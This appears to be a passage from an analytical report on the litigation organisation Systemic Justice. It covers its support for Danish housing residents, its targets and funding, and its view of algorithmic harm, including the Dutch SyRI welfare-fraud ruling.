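Lawmakers have kept the law. The housing minister, Jacob Mark, said he was satisfied with the Supreme Court's decision and that the law strengthens security, cohesion and integration. Gammelgaard (2026) reported on 1 December in *Ekspert advarer mod dansk parallelsamfundslov* that the number of estates on the government's list of "parallel societies" had fallen from five to four that year, and that Danish politicians were celebrating. More than a thousand people have had to move out of Mjølnerparken. If the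 residents win now, a court may have trouble returning flats that the owners have sold or rebuilt.

### Systemic Justice's part in the Danish case

Systemic Justice did not bring the Mjølnerparken case, which residents filed before the organisation existed. Its closest link to the case is Susheela Math, who led the Open Society Justice Initiative's work on it before becoming Systemic Justice's head of legal in July 2025.

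Systemic Justice's own contribution began with its support for Almen Modstand, a movement that had taken part in the 2022 roundtables. By the end of 2024, Systemic Justice had helped the movement raise money, held workshops, translated its toolkit into Danish and mapped the existing and pending cases against the laws, so that residents could see where they could still bring a challenge. The residents had also started to design their own litigation strategy, aimed at the causes of the policy. In 2025 Systemic Justice worked with residents, their Danish lawyers and the Justice Initiative to prepare for the EU judgment. On the day of the judgment, it organised a press conference in Mjølnerparken's community centre, so that reporters heard from residents on their own estate.

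Math has since taught the ruling to other lawyers. The slides from her April 2026 seminar, Math (2026), in *Discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin*, end with how to apply it "in your own decisions", which suggests that judges attended. But none of this tests community-driven litigation as a way of running a case, since another organisation supported the lawsuit from the start.

### Results beside targets

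Systemic Justice has mostly met or beaten its targets for preparation, which are set out in its strategic plan and its report on 2024.

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory workshops | At least 6 a year | 8 workshops in 2024, 14 in 2025 |
| New litigation readiness journeys in 2025 | At least 2 | 3 |
| New toolkit languages in 2025 | At least 2 | 3 (Arabic, Dutch, Somali) |
| Litigation partnerships by the end of 2026 | At least 6 | About 5 described in the report on 2025 |
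| First case by a partner | During 2025 | None announced |

The workshop figures may not be strictly comparable, because Systemic Justice does not explain whether it counts a workshop spread over several months once or several times. The count of partnerships is generous because it includes the beauty products collective and Almen Modstand as well as the three new readiness journeys.

One of those journeys, on intersex rights, grew out of a 2024 workshop in Ankara. Activists there want to stop doctors performing "corrective" operations on intersex children. Another concerns disability and gender justice. The third is about schooling for children with special educational needs in England, particularly Black children. The partner, Global Child and Maternal Health, has published research on racial disparities in the system. Systemic Justice reports that Black children are more likely to be identified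 as having extra needs but less likely to get support. Affected families have already listed the structural changes they want. Systemic Justice planned to continue journeys in France, the United Kingdom and Turkey in 2026.

Two other early collaborations from 2024, with seasonal farmworkers in Spain and with people challenging discrimination against Muslims in Denmark, are not among the new journeys. They may have stalled or ended, or may be moving slowly.

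Systemic Justice has been slower to publish documents that would let outsiders judge its work. In its report on 2024, it promised to publish its litigation methods. It planned to publish a strategic plan for 2027–2031 in June 2026, but its history page, written after an anniversary event on 29 June, still describes the plan as in development. Its existing plan also schedules an external evaluation of its first five years for 2026. By early December, none of the three appeared to have been published. The organisation did hold a strategic review, consulting partners, lawyers and funders, but its founder guided the first stage and its team designed the rest.

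### Less money and a new director

Systemic Justice's income fell 37%, from EUR 2,174,364 in 2024 to EUR 1,371,146 in 2025. Those totals include the estimated value of free help, such as law firms' unpaid work, which fell from EUR 178,434 to EUR 11,122. Without it, income fell 32%. The organisation doesn't explain the fall. Some of it may come from the timing of grants, since a foundation that pays for several years at once raises income only in the year it pays.

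Foundations supplied 99% of the 2025 total. "Other sources", including private donations, brought in EUR 3,599. Under the strategic plan, no funder should provide more than 30% of turnover. None exceeded that limit in 2025, when the largest grants were at most EUR 250,000, or 18%. But the limit gives little protection if several foundations lose interest at the same time. Two of the four funders in the top band for 2024, the Oak Foundation and the European AI & Society Fund, are not among the named funders for 2025.

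Systemic Justice doesn't let funders choose its issues or partners, and it won't ask the communities it serves for donations. Both rules protect its partners but leave it with few sources of money other than foundations. That is a risk for an organisation that litigates, because a case can easily outlast the grants that first funded it.

In July 2025 Jansen Reventlow announced that she would step down as executive director, saying that the organisation was ready for someone with fresh energy. Saranel Benjamin, who had held leadership roles at the women's fund Mama Cash and at Oxfam GB, took over in September, with a handover planned to last until June 2026. Jonathan McCully, the co-founder who had built the legal team, left to write plays. The organisation therefore replaced both its director and its head of legal in the year it expected its first case, which could account for some of the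 delay, although Systemic Justice hasn't said so.

### Is five years too long?

Critics could fairly complain that Systemic Justice has spent five years and several million euros without bringing a lawsuit. The delay also harms the people it wants to help, because deadlines for legal claims pass, products stay on sale, and children leave school before anyone challenges how the school treated them. The Mjølnerparken residents waited five and a half years for their ruling, so a case that starts in 2027 might not reach a European court until the 2030s.

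Systemic Justice answers that it "will not rush people into legal action before they are ready". It wants partners to have legal knowledge, evidence, media training and support for trauma before they sue, and to set the pace themselves. A lawyer who hurried them into court to satisfy a funder would repeat the behaviour the organisation exists to change. The five years also overstate the delay somewhat, because the organisation spent 2022 on its consultation and began its first partnerships only in 2023.

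The Nøjsomhed ruling lends this answer some support. The tenants had the backing of a national human rights institution and still lost, partly for lack of evidence about who had been harmed, and their loss now affects other tenants in Denmark. But the Mjølnerparken case shows the value of suing early. The residents sued within about two years of the law's adoption, and without their case and the one from Slagelse, there would have been no EU ruling for anyone to use.

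Patience seems a good explanation for the three journeys that began in 2025, but a weaker one for the beauty products project. By the end of 2024, the collective had chosen its cases and was looking for lawyers, and Systemic Justice thought the first case was months away. The delay after that is hard to attribute to a refusal to rush people, unless the collective asked for more time.

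## How does Systemic Justice treat technology and algorithmic harm?

Jansen Reventlow had worked in digital rights, so people kept asking whether her new organisation worked on them too. In a 2022 essay, Systemic Justice objected that the question treats digital problems as separate from other struggles for justice. It argued that people build technology within existing power structures, so the technology reproduces and amplifies society's inequalities, and that challenging the technology alone addresses only symptoms.

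The essay discusses technology under each of the six consultation themes. For example, it places data centres that threaten local water supplies under climate justice and online court hearings under access to justice. Its examples from welfare and policing best illustrate its argument.

Benefit authorities use risk models to choose which claimants to investigate for fraud. If a model adds points for having a partner abroad, immigrants will tend to score higher. Investigators will then visit them more often and find more of their mistakes, which seems to confirm that the model works. A court could order the authority to drop that indicator. But officials who already suspect immigrants could pick another one, or go back to choosing names by hand.

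Systemic Justice argues that the racial profiling seen in stop and search is now part of police facial recognition, number plate readers and mobile fingerprint scanners. It also points to the "Gangs Matrix", a London police database of suspected gang members. If officers stop Black boys more often, more Black boys will end up in such a database, and being in it gives officers a reason to stop them again.

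The argument's weak point is the word "amplifies". If technology makes inequality worse, removing the technology should help somewhat, even if the inequality remains.

### Asking about technology directly

Jansen Reventlow told the European AI & Society Fund that Systemic Justice's 2022 consultation turned up less about technology than the organisation had expected. The fund then supported a follow-up in which Systemic Justice explicitly explored the role of AI and predictive technology, which it had not done in 2022.

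Participants may have said little about technology in 2022 because people rarely see the database behind a decision, or because they cared more about the police officer than about the scanner. The second explanation fits the essay fairly well, since it suggests that people experience policing or poverty as the problem and technology as a detail of it.

The 2024 follow-up, *Revisiting Systemic (In)justices*, is the source of the 12% figure on groups' use of the law. Partners across Europe added 1,785 community groups to the earlier map, and researchers interviewed 40 organisers, campaigners and activists from 19 countries. Systemic Justice selected groups for interview by region and theme. The findings on technology come from these interviews. The map can't show how many groups face a given kind of technology because it still sorts them by the same six themes, which don't include technology.

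Interviews like these can show how a harm happens, but not how common it is. The researchers asked about technology, so naturally people talked about it. The publisher has a stake in the findings because it had taken a position two years earlier and offers legal help to the groups it interviewed. The funder also has a stake, since it specialises in AI. That is no reason to disbelieve the activists, but Jansen Reventlow overstated what 40 interviews can show when she said they "made clear" that technology plays a key role in worsening social problems.

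### What governments use technology for

Systemic Justice sorts the interviewees' accounts into four uses of technology:

- **Identifying and excluding people.** An activist in Britain described police scanning someone's fingerprints during a stop and checking them against criminal and immigration databases. After a match, officers could ring a Home Office control centre for advice on whether to detain the person.
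- **Raising borders, including around services.** Greece watches for migrants with drones and heartbeat sensors. People who get past the border may then need digital ID for social services or education, and an online form for a visa, often without a reliable device or connection.
- **Concealing harm.** Technology looks clean and efficient, so it can give an alibi to the people who made a decision. One organiser said that technology makes mistakes but people believe the evidence it produces.
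- **Controlling activism.** A pro-democracy campaigner knew of 450 arrests in one month, most of them for something the person had done online, such as liking a message or subscribing to a Telegram channel.

Technology can also help the people affected by the third and fourth uses. Activists rely on digital communication to reach people, and a researcher described how migrants at the Greek-Turkish border used their phones to film killings and posted the footage, which made it possible to investigate the killings.

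Surprisingly few of the examples involve AI, although the study was meant to explore it. A fingerprint scanner connected to two databases is fairly ordinary equipment, but it is frightening because it can turn a police stop into an immigration check. The interviews therefore better support the essay's claim that technology should be considered together with policing and border control than any claim about algorithms.

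### From central records to housing policy in Denmark

In the study's most detailed example, an organiser who works against Islamophobia in Denmark describes how the state's records on each resident lead, through several steps, to policy aimed at particular neighbourhoods. Other evidence supports some of these steps.

| Step in the account | Independent support |
|---|---|
| The state keeps information on everyone under a central ID system. | Strong. Denmark has given residents a personal number since 1968. |
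| Schools, job centres and other institutions can see all of it. | None offered. Systemic Justice cites no law or document. |
| Analysts combine the "non-Western" category with data on where people live. | Strong for housing. The "Ghetto Package" requires a count for each estate. |
| The results shape policies that harm "non-Western" people. | Strong on the policy, since estates above the 50% threshold can lose most of their public family housing. Courts are still dealing with whether this is ethnic discrimination. |

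The second half of the chain holds up for housing, largely because of the EU court's account of the law. The second step rests on one person's word, as does the further claim that the ID system sorts individuals' access to social services by the "non-Western" category, whatever their citizenship. The housing laws don't establish this claim about individuals, because they apply to whole estates.

The confirmed steps in the chain don't require an algorithm. Officials count residents and compare the total with a threshold that politicians chose. The organiser added that Ukrainian refugees technically counted as "non-Western" until lawmakers passed a special law that let them live in areas above the threshold, a change that required no new database.

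Susheela Math, the head of legal, seems to see the problem the same way. After the EU ruling in December 2025, she called on Denmark to repeal the legislation, abolish the category and compensate the victims, according to Systemic Justice's report on 2025. Her statement did not mention the ID system.

### What the ruling against SyRI changed

In the Netherlands, campaigners did attack a piece of technology, and they won. SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie* ("system risk indication"), was a system for finding people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021), in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, describe how a project worked:

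1. Several public bodies, such as a city council and the tax authority, proposed a neighbourhood to search.
2. A minister approved the project after advice from a steering group made up of the bodies involved.
3. The bodies pooled their data on residents, replaced names with codes and ran the data through a secret risk model. The law allowed 17 broad types of data, including health, education and finances.
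4. Ministry staff checked the people whom the model flagged and sent risk reports to the relevant authority, which could then investigate them.

Residents did not find out that the state had used their data unless an investigation followed. The government confirmed in court that it had used SyRI only in "problem" neighbourhoods, where incomes were low. Dutch media reported in 2019 that SyRI had not uncovered any fraud.

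The coalition that sued included privacy and civil rights groups, the trade union FNV, the National Clients' Council and two authors, according to Privacy First's *SyRI algorithm system banned after court ruling*. The council represents people on benefits, so the people SyRI targeted at least had an organisation speaking for them in the case. On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court found that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life and declared it not binding, according to the court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*.

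Jansen Reventlow, then still at the Digital Freedom Fund (DFF), called the SyRI case a good example of effective strategic litigation against discrimination in the use of technology in Human Rights Pulse's *Dutch court finds SyRI algorithm violates human rights norms in landmark case*. The case also had effects beyond SyRI. The employment agency began reviewing its fraud systems and many local councils questioned theirs, according to DFF's *The SyRI Victory*. The tax service also shut down a fraud detection system, though the data protection authority was already investigating it. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020) credits the activists with getting public organisations to think about less repressive alternatives.

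The claimants won because the judges objected to SyRI's secrecy and weak safeguards, not because they found discrimination. The judges recognised a risk that SyRI treated poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud, but they couldn't check because the state would not reveal the model. They also did not find that searching only "problem" neighbourhoods was disproportionate in itself. Appelman and colleagues worry that this approach makes discrimination look like a technical fault that transparency can fix. They also point out that human rights review barely examines the policy behind such a system. A government could satisfy much of the judgment by building a more transparent SyRI for the same purpose.

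Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction*, an investigation with the Dutch programme Argos, found that government officials were still profiling people in dozens of low-income neighbourhoods after the SyRI ruling. The steering group that had advised on SyRI was at the centre of these projects. One risk indicator was being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare. A mother of three near Amsterdam told the reporters that fraud controllers had threatened her benefits, gone through the family's laundry and asked if her husband was having an affair. A model may have helped choose which buildings to visit, but it did not determine what the controllers did there.

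It took further pressure to stop these projects. After months of reporting, the government announced in November 2023 that it would halt all of its "neighbourhood-oriented" work on benefit fraud (Lighthouse Reports, 2024).

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal also supports the symptoms argument. The tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and its risk tool disproportionately flagged parents without Dutch nationality. But the authority had been wrongly demanding money back since the late 2000s, years before it had the tool. In 2013 it received a larger budget on condition that it reduce fraud, and it introduced the tool shortly afterwards. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories* concludes that campaigners must also confront the political climate in which officials treat poor and immigrant people as suspects. Its authors are not impartial, because their project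 had contributed to a UN expert's intervention against SyRI, but that makes their disappointment with the victory more persuasive.

They also feared a new data-sharing law that critics called "Super SyRI". The version that took effect on 1 March 2025 covers four existing partnerships, which deal with organised crime, money laundering and complex care and safety problems, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). The Dutch technology site Computable reports that, unlike SyRI's targets, people receive a notice when the organisations exchange their data. The FNV and the National Clients' Council still fear that the law will lead to new benefits scandals.

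"Symptom fighting" is therefore about half right as a description of the SyRI case. The ruling ended a secret system and made other authorities more careful, which mattered to people in the neighbourhoods they searched. But officials kept using similar methods to look for fraud among the same people for more than three years.

### Why sue over technology at all?

In *Revisiting Systemic (In)justices*, Systemic Justice writes that regulating AI cannot do justice to the harms people experience, and one interviewee warns that "stopping the tech won't stop the harms". The paper also proposes closer scrutiny of how government agencies use technology, with a view to judicial review and strategic litigation, but does not quite reconcile this proposal with those doubts about targeting technology.

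Some interviewees wanted better regulation, while others wanted communities to ask first whether anyone needs a given technology. They also called for alternatives that don't involve technology, such as in-person asylum applications. These would help people without an internet connection, though officials could still reject applicants unfairly.

The two positions are compatible if a lawsuit challenges the policy as well as the tool. People in a Dutch neighbourhood could have challenged the risk model together with the home searches and the practice of looking for fraud only where poor people live. Such a case would be harder to win, since the judges in The Hague did not condemn the choice of neighbourhoods, but it would be closer to what Systemic Justice says it wants. A community-driven case might well take that form, because residents would probably complain about the home searches first.

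Systemic Justice has not brought a case about algorithmic harm or announced that it is preparing one. None of the litigation projects in its report on 2025 is about an algorithm. This is consistent with letting communities choose, and with the essay, which does not treat technology as a separate field. But the essay also included a promise to address problems "across the digital and non-digital context". The closest example so far is the Danish work, which involves an official count of "non-Western" residents.

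### Is the digital rights field too remote?

Systemic Justice describes the digital rights field as dominated by white-led organisations and academics who are "divorced from the realities of tech and data harms". It says they focus on privacy and AI ethics while local groups deal with police surveillance and the loss of services. Jansen Reventlow told the European AI & Society Fund that the two sides don't speak the same language.

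Jansen Reventlow knows the field well, having run one of its main funders. But *Revisiting Systemic (In)justices* gives no figures on who leads or works for digital rights groups, and at one point it wrongly describes the technology industry as dominated by these groups.

Academic work gives the criticism firmer support. *Data justice* (Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero, 2022) traces part of the problem to the response to Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about mass surveillance. Campaigns for privacy and encryption gained prominence, as did the idea that surveillance affects everyone equally, although its burdens fall mostly on poor and marginalised people. The paper discusses a proposal by Seeta Peña Gangadharan and Jędrzej Niklas to "decentre" technology. People with a history of struggle against oppression would define the problem, and the problem and its solution might turn out not to be about data.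 Systemic Justice takes a very similar position.

The same article cites a good counterexample, the SyRI case, which it describes as a success for a coalition of welfare and digital rights groups. At least some privacy campaigners had noticed who lived in the neighbourhoods the government was searching.

Jansen Reventlow's view of the technology industry is harsher still. She told the fund that racial capitalism and oppression shaped the industry, and that technology built "for good" will therefore "never truly attain justice", because it won't dismantle the systems at the industry's root. This is a sensible warning about companies that offer an app as the answer to racism, but it is too strong as a general rule. The footage from the Greek-Turkish border could help to hold someone responsible for a killing, even though it did not dismantle the industry that made the phones. The 2022 essay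 is more hopeful, since it describes technology as amplifying the inequalities "we choose to maintain", which people could choose not to maintain.

Digital rights organisations have mostly agreed with the criticism. Jansen Reventlow praised the Digital Freedom Fund (DFF) and EDRi for continuing the decolonising process after she left. Their draft programme, *Decolonising the Digital Rights Field in Europe* (2023), aims to address "power dynamics in the field". DFF has also worked on the language problem. According to its *Digital Rights for All*, workshops with social justice groups led to a toolkit that explains technical jargon from a social justice perspective.

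A more substantial change came in November 2025, when an outside group representing the wider community made all of DFF's grant decisions for the first time. Vink (2025) reported in *Winter 2025/2026 update on new grants* that the group approved 13 grants worth EUR 370,000. This is still a pilot, and DFF could take the power back, but it gives outsiders control over money, which is harder to do than inviting them to a workshop.

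Work that joins the two fields has also started to receive funding. Luminate's *Digital Freedom Fund (DFF)* reports that the foundation committed $400,000 over two years to a Digital Justice Fund at Weaving Liberation, the entity that grew out of the decolonising process. In February 2026, the European Network Against Racism (ENAR) published *Contributions from social justice to the digital justice ecosystem*, a guide for social justice organisations that want to take up digital issues. It advises them to join networks, document digital harms and form partnerships, and names EDRi and AlgorithmWatch among the organisations to know.

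ENAR warns that meaningful participation requires an invitation, accessibility and real power. Groups had told Jansen Reventlow much the same when she ran DFF. ENAR's answer is to help such groups enter the digital field. At Systemic Justice, by contrast, a tenants' association would start with housing and turn to the landlord's database only if the tenants thought it mattered.
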